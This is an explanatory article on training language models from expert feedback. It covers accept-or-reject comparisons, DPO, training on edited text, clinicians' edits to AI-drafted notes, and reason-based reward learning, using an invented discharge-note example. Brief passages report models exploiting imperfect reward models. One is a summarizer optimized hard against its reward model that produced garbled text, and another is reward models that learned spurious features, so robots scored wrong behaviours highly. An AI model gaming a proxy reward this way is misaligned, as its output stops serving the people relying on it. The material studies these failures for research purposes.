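# Learning from expert corrections: explanations, confidence and style as training feedback

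## What accept-or-reject feedback leaves out

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Its developers first train it on a very large body of text, then adjust it using human judgments of its answers. For most of these judgments, a person clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on an answer, or picks one of two answers, without giving a reason. This is called accept-or-reject feedback.

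Experts who use these systems at work, such as lawyers and doctors, often fix a flawed draft instead of just accepting or rejecting it. The correction shows what to change, and the expert may also explain why, say how sure they are, and note where the same change would be wrong. Whether any of this reaches the model depends on the training method.

### Training after pretraining

The first stage, pretraining, produces a base model, which continues text instead of answering questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of Meta's large model Llama 3.1 405B. When prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version produced George W. Bush, followed by the governor of Florida, and then a series of dates and fragments of website text. Post-training refers to what developers do next, and *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical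 guide to it, lists much the same stages as Lambert.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce good answers that developers have paired with prompts. At each token (a word or part of a word), training penalizes the model for giving a low probability to the next token in the answer. Pretraining uses the same penalty on different data, though fine-tuning usually doesn't apply it to the prompt's tokens. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts at this stage for InstructGPT, an early model of this kind, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The method treats every token in the target answer as right and has no way to represent one answer as worse than another.

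People find it easier to compare two answers than to write a good one, so the next stage runs on comparisons. A reward model is a model trained on human judgments to score outputs. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its reading of a prompt and an answer into a single number. Ouyang and colleagues trained theirs on rankings of outputs for 33,000 prompts. The link between the numbers and people's choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

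P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being chosen. The higher-scoring answer has a 73% chance if the gap is 1 and a 95% chance if the gap is 3. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to every score leaves the probabilities the same. Training adjusts the scores so that the formula gives high probability to the choices people made.

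Reinforcement learning then trains the model to write answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The penalty matters because the scores only approximate human judgment. In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, researchers optimized hard against a reward model for summaries and got lines such as "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". Where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or code, developers can reward correct results directly, and this kind of training takes up a growing share of computing power. No such program exists for checking whether a letter is well written, and the *Rufus-Air* (2026) training recipe, for example, still uses a reward model for open-ended quality.

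Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains a model without a separate reward model. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) started from the goal just described, high reward minus a penalty for drift, and showed that it has an exact solution. In that solution, an answer's reward equals β · log(π(answer) / π_ref(answer)), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Here π is the probability under the model in training, π_ref is the probability under the starting model, and β is the strength of the penalty. The prompt term cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula is applied to two answers to the same prompt. Developers can therefore compute the loss directly from a preference pair, meaning two outputs for the same input, one marked as better. Each training step raises the probability of the better output relative to the worse one, with a stronger adjustment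 when the model currently has them in the wrong order. Lambert reports that reinforcement learning tends to perform slightly better in direct comparisons, but DPO is much simpler to run. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examines the training of the open models OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, which included DPO in both cases.

### Why one comparison carries at most one bit

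A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a learner already expects the expert to prefer A with probability p, the verdict provides −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits on average. This average is highest, at one bit, when p is 50%, and falls to 0.29 bits when p is 95%. The learner can't get more information about the expert's preferences than the verdict contains, so it can learn at most one bit on average from a single comparison.

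Questions with more possible answers can convey more information per answer. Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Labels*, compared three kinds of question for teaching a program to sort words by sentiment. A plain positive-or-negative label has two possible answers. Picking one word out of four and labeling it has eight, so it conveys up to three bits. Ranking all four words and marking where the positive ones end has 120. With simulated annotators, the program needed 1,310 labels, 468 selections or 191 rankings to reach 75% accuracy. But richer questions take longer to answer. The researchers used data from human participants to model response times of roughly 4.4, 6.5 and 17.3 seconds. At those speeds, reaching 75% accuracy would take about 95 minutes of labels, 51 of selections or 55 of rankings, so ranking saved no time over selecting.

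The one-bit ceiling is also generous, because it assumes that the judge noticed what matters. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models a choice like this:

log-odds of choosing A = default bias + attention × true difference in value

If a judge is completely inattentive and has no bias, the choice is a coin flip, with a full bit of randomness and no information about which answer is better. An even split among judges can therefore mean either that the answers are about equally good or that one is much worse and the judges missed it. Bradley-Terry training treats both cases as a small gap. In Xing's model, halving the judges' attention roughly quadruples the number of verdicts needed, and without knowing how attentive the judges were, we can't distinguish the two cases however many verdicts we collect.

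Xing looked at 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare anonymous models, and found more circular patterns (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A) than chance would produce. A single score per model can't represent these patterns. Uneven attention would explain them, but so would pooling votes from different people on different prompts, so the result is suggestive at best of uneven attention in practice.

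Feedback collectors also discard information. Lambert describes early work at Anthropic in which labelers marked their preference on an eight-point scale, but training used only which response they preferred. The preferred response may also be incorrect, because the labeler only has to prefer it to the alternative.

### A corrected discharge note

An invented example, which later sections also use, illustrates this loss. A model reads the chart of a patient who is leaving the hospital and drafts her discharge note, which her family doctor will read to learn what happened and what to do next. The hospital doctor makes four changes to the draft before signing it.

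| Part of the note | Model's draft | Doctor's version | Where the change comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose | Antibiotic, 750 mg a day | Antibiotic, 500 mg a day | The chart, which the model had |
| Diagnosis | "Pneumonia" | "Probable pneumonia" | The doctor's reading of the evidence |
| Layout | Bullet points | Prose | The doctor's taste |
| History | No mention | She stopped using her inhaler two weeks before admission | The patient told the doctor; the model's input doesn't have it |

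Each row is an atomic edit, the smallest change that serves a single intention of the editor. The dose is a grounded edit, one that the model's input can justify. The inhaler is an ungrounded edit, because the model could not have known about it. The switch to prose is a stylistic preference, which doesn't change the facts. "Probable" is grounded if the X-ray report in the chart is hedged, but not if the doubt comes from the doctor's own examination of the patient's chest. *Actionable Feedback* (2026), a study of clinicians' edits to AI-drafted notes, classifies real edits in a similar way.

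Suppose the hospital turns this into accept-or-reject feedback, keeping only the two notes and a label saying that the edited one is preferred. This is common, and *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) classes edited responses as a special case of pairwise comparison. Each of the four changes either contributed to the preference or didn't, which makes 2⁴ = 16 combinations. The label rules out only the combination in which none contributed, leaving 15 that range from a single contributing change to all four.

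Training does not by itself settle which of the changes mattered. Suppose the gap in score between the two notes is the sum of what each change contributes, and the reward model learns a gap of 3, which gives the edited note a 95% chance of being preferred. The model could reach that gap by assigning 0.75 to each of the four changes, or by assigning 3 to the prose and zero to everything else. The Bradley-Terry loss on this pair is the same either way, but the second model would score a flowing note with the wrong dose above a bulleted note with the right one. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, describe the same problem for a robot whose user wants large boxes, when every large box in the training comparisons is red.

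This verdict carries much less than the maximum of one bit, because the doctor wrote the edited version and anyone could guess that the doctor would prefer it. If the learner was 99% sure beforehand, the verdict provides about 0.08 bits. The count of 15 also assumes that no change counts against the edited version. If a colleague judges the two notes instead, some changes may count against it, for example because the colleague likes bullets. If each change can help, hurt or do nothing, and at least one helps, there are 65 possible combinations.

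The hospital could still learn which changes matter by collecting more comparisons. It could show the doctor the draft next to four versions, each with one change, and ask for a careful verdict on each. It could also wait for other notes in which the changes occur separately. The first method takes expert time on every note, and the second fails if the doctor always fixes the layout and the dose together.

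The other reply is stronger. It holds that the one-bit limit applies only to the verdict, and the hospital also has the doctor's text. Comparing the two notes shows that the doctor changed 750 to 500, and this extra information is the main reason to prefer corrections to clicks. Supervised fine-tuning can use the edited note as a target, and DPO can use both notes. But the text shows all four changes with equal prominence and, like the click, doesn't show why the doctor made them.

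### What else the doctor could supply

A 1989 scheme from education research divides feedback into verification, which is whether the answer was right, and elaboration, which is everything else. *Let Me Teach You* (Borges, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) applies this scheme to language models. Accept-or-reject feedback provides only verification. The doctor could elaborate in at least three ways.

A rationale is a short stated reason for a judgment or an edit. For the dose, the doctor could write, "The discharge dose has to match the medication chart." Without that rationale, the change from 750 to 500 fits several rules, such as that lower doses are safer, that 500 is the standard dose of this drug, or that notes should follow the chart. The rationale identifies the last rule, the only one of the three that still works for the next patient, whose chart has 750. It also shows that the dose was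 among the changes that counted, which cuts the 15 combinations to eight. A rationale for every edit would cut them to one. The doctor could instead write a critique, which consists of comments on what is wrong with the draft as a whole and how to fix it, and doesn't require an edited version.

A degree of certainty gives the learner different information. The doctor might be sure of the dose but put the chance of pneumonia at 70%. Doubt about the diagnosis is easily confused with doubt about the edit, but the doctor can be quite certain that "probable" is the right word for the note. Stated confidence in an edit lets a learner distinguish settled corrections from close calls and give the close calls less weight. This confidence also differs from strength of preference, which the eight-point scale measured, because the doctor may be entirely sure that prose is only a little better than bullets.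 Stated confidence is worth recording to the extent that it is calibrated, meaning that it matches the actual rate of being right. Of all the diagnoses to which this doctor gives 70%, about 70% should turn out to be correct.

Last, the doctor could add an exception: "For patients with poor kidney function, don't copy the dose. Leave it for a doctor to check." The kidneys clear many drugs from the body, so an ordinary dose can build up in such a patient. The exception marks the correction's scope, the cases it is meant to cover. The edited note alone doesn't show whether the correction applies only to this patient, to this antibiotic, or to every drug in every note the model drafts. Applying a correction outside its scope is overgeneralization, and the rationale can encourage it, because "has to match the medication chart" sounds like a rule without exceptions. The layout raises a milder form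 of the same issue, since prose may be the hospital's house style or just one doctor's habit.

None of these ideas is new. OpenAI's account of its 2020 summarization work already listed edits and explanations as kinds of feedback to try after binary comparisons, and left open which kinds would work best. They are hard to use partly because standard training methods accept only certain formats. Supervised fine-tuning takes a target text, and the standard reward-model and DPO losses take a pair of texts with one marked as better. The edited note fits either format without conversion. A sentence about the medication chart, a figure of 70% and a warning about kidneys fit neither, so somebody has to convert them first, for instance into extra example notes or a weight on each pair.

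## Training on the corrected text

When the doctor signs the corrected discharge note, the hospital has the chart the model worked from, the model's draft and the doctor's version. Developers can train on this record in three ways. They can teach the model to write the edited version, teach it to prefer the edited version to the draft, or measure how much the doctor changed and teach it to write drafts that need less editing. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2025) analyzes all three mathematically and tests the first two, alone and combined, using language models in place of human users.

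### One edit, three objectives

Write x for the input (here the chart), y for the draft and y′ for the edited version. Imitation is supervised fine-tuning with the edited version as the target:

maximize the average of log π(y′ | x)

Here π(y′ | x) is the probability the model being trained assigns to the edited text. The draft doesn't appear in the formula, and any mistake the doctor overlooked counts as correct.

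Preference training uses both texts. With DPO, the objective is:

maximize the average of log P(y′ preferred to y)

where P comes from the Bradley-Terry formula, with DPO's rewards as the scores. This requires only that the edited version beat the draft, so it suits an editor who improves a text without perfecting it.

The third objective treats editing as a cost. Misra and colleagues measure the cost by Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the draft into the edited version. A cost model learns to predict this number from the input and the draft, and reinforcement learning then trains the drafting model, with the usual penalty for drift:

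minimize the average of [predicted cost of y + β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))]

A draft that the doctor signs unchanged receives no penalty. But the penalty depends on how many words change, regardless of how much each change matters. Changing a dose from 750 to 500 takes one substitution, while turning bullets into prose might take twenty, so a model trained this way would reduce its penalty far more by fixing the layout than by fixing the dose. The researchers didn't try this objective, citing the difficulty of implementing it. The closest system in use is probably *NES* (2025), which suggests a programmer's next code edit. Its training gives a reward of 1 for matching the developer's actual edit exactly, partial credit for a similarity above 0.5, and −1 for anything else. However, NES learns from developers' edits to code rather than from corrections to a draft that the system wrote.

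Which training objective works best depends partly on how thorough the editor is. Suppose that, whatever the draft, the editor produces the ideal text with probability at least γ. Misra and colleagues prove that the edited texts are then at most 1 − γ times as far from the ideal as the drafts were. A model trained to imitate the edited texts learns to reproduce this remaining distance. With a thorough editor (γ = 0.8), it is at most a fifth of the original distance, but with a casual one (γ = 0.1) it could be nine-tenths, and collecting more edits of the same kind won't reduce it.

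Preference training avoids this limit but relies on other assumptions. If y′ is twice as likely as y under the ideal model, the editor must be twice as likely to change y into y′ as to change y′ into y, and the same must hold for any other ratio. The recorded texts must also resemble what the trained model will write. Real editors may well violate the first condition, since habit and hurry also affect what people change. The cost objective looks best when editing cost follows a simple rule and the starting model already writes good answers fairly often.

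To test the predictions, the researchers had Llama 3.1 8B write summaries and emails, and a larger model, Qwen3 32B, play the user and edit them according to hidden preferences such as "bullet points" or "brief". A strong user applied every preference, while a weak user applied a random selection each time. Each kind of user produced 20,000 edited summaries and 10,000 edited emails for training. The researchers then tested the trained models on 200 new requests, all from the strong user. The table gives the average edit distance divided by the draft's length, so lower is better.

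| Training method | Summaries, strong user | Summaries, weak user | Emails, strong user | Emails, weak user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference (DPO) | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Imitation and preference losses added together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Switching among the trained models during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

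The results on summaries fit the theory of imitation well. Imitating the strong user's edits nearly halved later editing, while imitating the weak user's hardly reduced it. DPO was less consistent. It did best or nearly best on emails, but worse than no training on the strong user's summaries. Training on the sum of the two losses cut the editing of those summaries by 78% but hardly helped with the weak user's emails.

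The last row describes a safeguard against choosing the wrong method. For each new request, a program picks the trained model whose drafts have needed the least editing so far, with some allowance for models it has rarely tried. Misra and colleagues report that switching between models this way gave the smallest worst-case shortfall against the best method, but the shortfall was 0.159 for switching and 0.161 for the added losses, which is a tie. The added losses also did better in three of the four settings. Every row that involves DPO needs caution too, because those models tended to repeat themselves until they ran out of space, and the researchers cut off the repetition before measuring.

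Combining imitation with preference training also helped when the corrections came from people. Translators routinely correct machine translations before publication, a practice called post-editing. In *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*, Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024) trained a model on 7,000 such corrections from English to German and 9,290 from English to Russian, using a close relative of DPO for the preference step. The starting model was poor at Russian and often translated its own instructions instead of the source text. It scored 65 out of 100 on an automatic measure of quality. Preference training alone raised the score to 73, imitation alone to 94, and imitation followed by a combined loss to 95. In German, which the model could already translate into, all the methods scored between 97 and 98.

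Two differences between preference training and imitation explain the Russian result. Preference training changes how the model ranks the draft and the edited text. If both are unlikely under the model, both can stay unlikely while it keeps writing something else, whereas imitation directly makes the edited text likely. Imitation also uses the drafts that the translator approved unchanged, which made up 57% of the Russian data and which preference training can't use because the two texts are identical.

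### Training only on the changed words

Imitation computes the loss over the whole corrected text. If a doctor changes one word in a 300-word model-written note, that word contributes roughly 1/300 of the loss, and the other 299 train the model to write what it had already written. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) computes the loss only on the changed words.

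Their method starts from a text that the model has produced itself. An editor finds the first place where the text breaks an instruction and replaces as little as possible there. The model then continues writing from the corrected text, the editor looks for the next violation, and the cycle repeats up to ten times. The researchers discard any text that still fails. For each correction, the loss is:

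−log π(corrected words | the input and everything written before the error)

Corrections average less than two tokens in length. A second term of equal weight covers the text the model wrote between corrections and penalizes predictions that drift from the original model's. In the discharge note, the first term would train the model to write "500" where it wrote "750", and the unchanged lines would serve only to keep the rest of its behavior close to the original model's.

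The task in this study was to follow instructions about the reasoning a model writes before its answer, such as reasoning in capitals, in another language or without commas. Scripts and GPT-5, rather than people, made the corrections. Qwen3-32B followed the instructions 13% of the time before training, 40% after imitating the full corrected texts, and 87% after training on only the corrected words of the same texts. The comparison between these two training methods is the most informative in the study because the texts were identical. The methods also differed in the penalty for drift, but training on only the corrected words still reached 85% without that penalty. Reinforcement learning with a reward for following the instructions reached 64%.

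Training the model to imitate complete answers by GPT-5 produced 92% compliance, but accuracy on a set of olympiad mathematics problems fell from 61% to 43%. Training on corrected words reduced accuracy only to 57%. In a variant that collected fresh edits as the model improved, compliance reached 97% and accuracy on the mathematics problems was 59%. But on three kinds of instruction that were absent from training, compliance was only 34% with this variant, compared with 68% with the fixed set of edits. The researchers suggest that once the model has stopped making its first mistakes, fresh edits concentrate on the mistakes that remain within the trained categories.

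These instructions concern form, and there is less evidence that the method can improve substance. In another test, a model learned to draft an answer, check it against the user's requirements and revise it, while GPT-5.4 corrected mistaken checks and added missing ones. When a prompt set a single requirement of a kind used in training, compliance rose from 85% to 96%, but for other kinds it fell from 93% to 91%. The model flagged only 18% of its 631 faulty drafts, so it did not go on to revise most of them.

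Preference training can also target individual passages. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators marked the passages they disliked and said what was wrong. The model then rewrote those passages one at a time, and each step produced a preference pair whose two texts differed in a single passage. Such pairs worked better than ordinary A-or-B rankings or pairs built from complete rewrites. A hospital could do something similar with edits it already has, by applying the doctor's four changes to the draft one after another. Each of the four resulting pairs would isolate one change, so it would be clear which change the model was being trained on. The pairs would not show how much each change matters, since they all carry the same label.

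Corrected text is useful even without training. *In-Place Feedback* tested a method in which users edit a model's answer directly and the model continues from the edited version. On several benchmarks, this gave better results than sending comments over several turns and used fewer tokens.

Local training assumes that the model could have made each change itself. That assumption is false for the sentence about the inhaler, and a loss on only the changed words would give that sentence more weight than ordinary imitation does.

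### What clinicians change

The fullest evidence on such edits comes from *Actionable Feedback*, by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, Johns Hopkins University and the company Abridge AI. They examined 30,000 anonymized patient encounters from 2023 to 2026, covering more than 50 specialties in the United States. In each one, an ambient scribe, which is software that listens to the visit, drafted the note and a clinician then edited it. The researchers analyzed the section of the note that gives the clinician's assessment and plan.

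The researchers estimate that over 45% of the edited notes contained at least one ungrounded edit. A language model flagged 57% of the notes. One researcher then checked 20 encounters by hand and judged 80% of the cases correct, which gives 45.6% (0.57 × 0.80). The sample is small, so even if it was drawn at random from the flagged notes, the true share of correct flags could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%, and the prevalence between about a third and a half. Ungrounded edits that the model missed would raise the prevalence. Even a third is a lot for software that works from the conversation, since clinicians also rely on examinations, old records and talks with colleagues.

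From these edits and earlier studies, the researchers built a classification with three axes.

The first separates clinical edits, which change medical content, from non-clinical edits, which change only format, organization or style. Clinical edits correct a factual error, add something omitted, cut inessential detail, make a statement more specific, or change how certain it sounds. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) found that real clinicians add hedging more often than they remove it.

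The second axis applies only to clinical edits and separates those the model's input supports (grounded) from those it doesn't. The third separates global edits, which most clinicians would make, from personal ones, which reflect the habits of one clinician or a small group. In the discharge note, the dose is clinical, grounded and global. The switch to prose is non-clinical and probably personal. The word "probable" is clinical, but it could be grounded or ungrounded, and global or personal, because some doctors hedge more than others. Personal and non-clinical edits therefore overlap but are not the same. Inferring one person's taste from edits is a separate problem.

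### How a correct edit can teach a model to invent facts

The doctor was right to record that the patient had stopped using her inhaler, but training pairs that sentence with a chart that doesn't contain the fact. Suppose that one in ten patients with charts like hers had stopped using an inhaler and told the doctor, who added the sentence each time. Because nothing in the chart distinguishes these patients from the others, the model that best fits the signed notes will write the sentence for one patient in ten, at random. Nine times out of ten, the sentence will be false.

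More training notes of the same kind would only make the model reproduce the one-in-ten rate more accurately. Having the model always choose its most probable next word would suppress this particular sentence but wouldn't remove the danger. If, in most notes, doctors add something the patient told them, and it differs from note to note, the most probable continuation is still a remark of that sort. The model will write one using whatever content was common in training.

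DPO has the same flaw, because the preferred text is the one that mentions the inhaler. The cost objective should handle the case better. If the draft leaves the sentence out, the doctor has to add it for one patient in ten, but if the draft includes it, the doctor has to delete it for nine in ten, so leaving it out means less editing. This holds only if the doctor notices false sentences and the cost model has seen drafts that contain them. Misra and colleagues didn't test the objective.

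A related effect depends on what a model knows from its earlier training rather than on what it can read in its input. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) summarizes 2024 work by Gekhman and colleagues, in which models learned new facts from fine-tuning more slowly than familiar ones. Once learned, the new facts could make a model more prone to errors about things it already knew. The inhaler problem doesn't depend on this effect, since it would arise even in a model with perfect medical knowledge.

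### Tagging edits and reverting them

Because real clinicians' edits aren't public, *Actionable Feedback* uses a semi-synthetic set built from 5,821 admissions in MIMIC-III, a public database of hospital records. Three small open models used the earlier notes in each record to draft the part of the discharge summary that describes what happened in the hospital. GPT-5.5 then edited each draft to match the summary a clinician had written for the same admission, first in medical content and then in style, so the added facts came from real clinicians. Nurse practitioners reviewed 25 of the edits, with three reviewing each one. By majority vote, they judged that all 25 were reasonable and that 21 agreed with the clinician's summary. The other four didn't change any medical content.

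A second program based on GPT-5.5, the edit tagger, compared the draft, the edited version and the earlier notes, listed every atomic edit, and classified each on the three axes. For Llama-3.1-8B, one of the drafting models, it found about 25 edits per summary, of which seven were ungrounded. To make a filtered training text, the researchers reverted the unwanted edits by deleting additions, restoring deletions and undoing substitutions. GPT-5.5 then repaired any broken sentences, though skipping the repairs made little difference to the results.

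The study used two filters. The milder one reverts ungrounded edits, and would take the inhaler out of the discharge note while keeping the prose. The stricter one also reverts personal edits, so the bullets would probably return. Reverting can also train the model on wording that the doctor rejected, an effect the study doesn't measure separately. If the doctor wrote "probable" because of something heard through a stethoscope, the filter restores plain "pneumonia" and training treats it as correct. Leaving that phrase out of the loss, following Yakovleva and colleagues, would avoid treating either version as correct.

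The researchers fine-tuned the three drafting models by imitation on raw or filtered edits. They measured agreement with clinicians using MEDCON, which compares the medical terms in a generated summary with those in the clinician's. They first removed from the clinicians' summaries any claims that annotators had found unsupported by the earlier notes. Their measures of groundedness included the share of a summary's claims that the earlier notes support and an accuracy rating from 1 to 5. The table gives the results for Qwen-2.5-7B, with all accuracy ratings converted to the 1-to-5 scale.

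| Fine-tuning data | MEDCON | Share of claims supported | Accuracy (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.253 | 0.900 | 3.39 |
| Raw edits | 0.380 | 0.753 | 1.94 |
| 30% of ungrounded edits reverted | 0.382 | 0.783 | 2.21 |
| 50% reverted | 0.372 | 0.811 | 2.40 |
| 75% reverted | 0.376 | 0.828 | 2.72 |
| All reverted | 0.371 | 0.880 | 3.32 |

Training on the raw edits brought the model's writing much closer to what clinicians write but made it much less faithful to the record. Reverting the ungrounded edits kept nearly all of the gain in agreement and undid most of the loss in faithfulness. The steady improvement from row to row is good evidence that the ungrounded edits caused that loss and that the gain in agreement came from elsewhere.

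Reverting the last quarter of the ungrounded edits raised the accuracy rating by 0.60, out of a total recovery of 1.38. A tagger that misses a quarter of such edits would therefore lose a large part of the benefit.

The other two models also lost accuracy after training on raw edits, Llama-3.1-8B from 2.92 to 1.95 and Gemma-3-4B from 2.32 to 2.14. After training on edits that passed the milder filter, Gemma reached 3.16, well above its score before training. Length doesn't explain the recovery, since Qwen's summaries grew from an average of 109 words before training to 220 after training on the filtered edits, and longer summaries have more room for unsupported claims. The stricter filter gave Qwen and Llama their best groundedness but smaller gains in agreement, so some of the edits it removed as personal were probably worth learning from.

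Nurse practitioners also compared summaries from the fine-tuned and original models for ten admissions, judging only how well the earlier notes supported them. The model trained on raw edits produced the better-supported summary in two cases and the worse one in eight. With the milder filter, the fine-tuned model was better in three, equal in six and worse in one. With the stricter filter, it was better in five, equal in one and worse in four. These counts agree with the automatic scores, but ten cases are weak evidence. If each model were equally likely to do better in each case, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur about 11% of the time.

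The filters depend on the tagger, whose labels matched those of experts only some of the time.

| Axis | Tagger's agreement with experts | How often the experts were unanimous |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical or non-clinical | 75% (18 of 24 edits) | 84% |
| Grounded or ungrounded | 78% (117 of 150 edits) | 63% |
| Global or personal | 52% (13 of 25 edits) | 64% |

The figures for groundedness are for Gemma's drafts, and those for the other two models are close. On the third axis the tagger did about as well as guessing, which is reason enough to distrust the stricter filter. The experts also disagreed with each other, which limits how closely any tagger could agree with them. As a check, the researchers repeated the tagging and filtering with Claude Opus 4.8 in place of GPT-5.5. Qwen's accuracy then recovered to 2.85, compared with 3.32 using GPT-5.5, but this was still far better than with raw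 edits. The choice of tagger therefore affects the size of the benefit.

### Simulated editors and real ones

The editor in this experiment had advantages that a busy doctor lacks. It worked from a finished summary and tried to make the whole draft match it. For Qwen, the edited versions averaged nearly three times the length of the drafts. A busy doctor will miss more errors, so real signed notes contain some that nobody corrected, and a model trained to imitate those notes would learn the errors too. The experiment provides little evidence of how much harm this would do.

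GPT-5.5 also made the edits, tagged them and reverted them, which may have made the edits unusually easy to recognize. Using Claude for the tagging solves only part of this problem, because GPT-5.5 still made the edits. MIMIC-III may also lack notes that the clinicians had. Some facts would then count as ungrounded only because a note is missing, which could inflate the share of ungrounded edits. These problems don't affect the reasoning about the inhaler, which requires only that the editor know something the model doesn't, but they make the measured size of the effect a poor guide to its size in a hospital.

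The simulated users of Misra and colleagues are artificial in a different way, because they edit from a written list of preferences and even the weak user never makes a change that conflicts with it. Real people change their minds, and two doctors on the same ward may edit in opposite directions. Misra and colleagues leave a human study for future work.

Real edits also become outdated when the drafting model is replaced, which none of these simulations include. *StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at Amazon, which wanted to improve a newer translation system using translators' corrections to an older system's drafts. People who correct a draft stay close to its wording, so many of the old edited translations were worse overall than what the new model already wrote, though they were still better in a few respects, such as following the company's style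 guide. A hospital that replaces its drafting model would have a similar collection of old edits.

Training the new model to imitate such edits pulls it back toward the old one. DPO controls only the gap in probability between the draft and the edit, so it can widen the gap by making an inferior edit more likely. Dhaipule and colleagues propose lowering the probability of both texts, the old draft's more than the edit's. Their method also penalizes the model if its own original answer becomes less likely, and limits how far its predictions can shift at each word.

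They tested the new method on English-to-Hindi translations, after selecting old edits that modernized style or fixed punctuation. A language model judged each translated segment on seven checks. The share of segments that passed all seven rose by 1.8 percentage points with imitation and by 14.9 with the new method. With DPO it fell by 0.4 points, which is within the noise. Professional translators judged 2,000 segments and found a similar gain of 13.8 points for the new method. On English-to-Turkish, where the researchers didn't select the edits, the new method gained 4.6 points according to the language model. The Hindi gains came mostly from style and fluency, while the share of segments that passed the accuracy check fell by 5.4 points according to the language model and 3.5 according to the translators.

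## Attaching reasons to preferences

A reward model learns from an expert's stated reason only if developers build the reason into the training loss. Most experiments on how to do this come from robotics, where researchers can control which features vary together. In most of these experiments, programs rather than people supply the preferences and reasons.

### How a reward model learns the wrong feature

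Hwang and colleagues describe a robot user who wants large boxes. In every training comparison, the preferred box is large and red, and the other is small and blue. Suppose a reward model gives a box s points for being large and c points for being red. As with the changes to the discharge note, any s and c that add up to 3 give the same training loss. When the choice is between a large blue box and a small red one, the gap in score is s − c. The chance of choosing the large box is 95% if size gets all 3 points, 50% if each feature gets half, and 5% if color gets them all.

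Training favors some of these solutions over others because neural networks tend to learn simple features before complicated ones, which is known as simplicity bias. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves, for a simplified setting, that a network learns the misleading feature faster than the real one early in training. In a camera image, color is probably easier to learn than relative size.

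In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed that ordinary tests can miss this problem, which they call causal confusion. They trained reward models on 52,326 simulated comparisons. In one task, a robot arm feeds a patient with a spoon. Most of the recorded attempts approached the mouth from the front, so the reward model learned to favor a smaller signed distance to the mouth instead of a smaller absolute distance. It ranked 97.6% of held-out comparisons correctly, yet it scored a spoon behind the patient's head higher than one at the mouth. A robot trained on this reward succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 99% for one trained on the true reward. In another task, scratching an itch, the reward model ranked 93% of comparisons correctly, but the robot succeeded only 1% of the time. The test comparisons contained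 the same coincidences as the training data, so they couldn't expose these errors.

More comparisons of the same kind don't correct the misplaced weight either. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) trace it in *Selective Tie Learning* to two properties of the data, neither of which changes with the number of comparisons. The irrelevant feature may differ on average between winners and losers, or it may vary together with a relevant feature.

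### How ReCouPLe uses a stated reason

Comparisons of large blue boxes with small red ones would solve the problem, but someone would first have to notice that color was misleading the model. Someone who gives the reason "because the box is larger" doesn't have to think of color. Hwang and colleagues' method, ReCouPLe (Reason-based Confusion Mitigation in Preference Learning), builds the reason into the loss in four steps.

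First, a language encoder turns the task description and the reason into two vectors, or lists of numbers, of equal length: θ for the task and ψ for the reason. The encoder is an existing model, T5, and training leaves it unchanged. Second, a trainable network turns each recorded behavior τ into a vector φ(τ) of the same length. The reward is the dot product of this vector with the task's:

r(τ) = φ(τ) · θ

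Third, ReCouPLe splits φ into a part along the reason and a part at right angles to it:

φ∥ = ((φ · ψ) / (ψ · ψ)) ψ

φ⊥ = φ − φ∥

Taking the dot product of each part with θ splits the reward into r∥ and r⊥, which add up to r.

Fourth, the loss requires the part along the reason to explain the preference and restrains the other part. Write D∥ for the preferred behavior's r∥ minus the rejected one's, and D⊥ for the same difference in r⊥. With σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), as in the Bradley-Terry formula, the terms are:

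- Reason loss: −log σ(D∥)
- Restraint, equality version (ReCouPLe-EC): D⊥²
- Restraint, inequality version (ReCouPLe-IC): −log σ(D∥ − D⊥) − log σ(D∥ + D⊥)
- Ratio penalty: max(0, |r∥| / (|r∥| + |r⊥|) − α)

Training minimizes a weighted sum of the reason loss, the ratio penalty and one of the two restraints. The equality restraint requires the two behaviors to score the same on everything except the reason. The inequality restraint requires only that the reason outweigh the rest. The ratio penalty keeps the reason's share of the reward below a chosen level α, so that the network doesn't assign the whole reward to the reason. The rest of the reward can still reflect whatever both behaviors share, such as a firm grip.

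In the inequality version, D∥ − D⊥ is the gap that would result if the two behaviors exchanged everything unrelated to the reason. The loss therefore amounts to training on both the real pair and an imaginary one, large blue against small red, with the same verdict.

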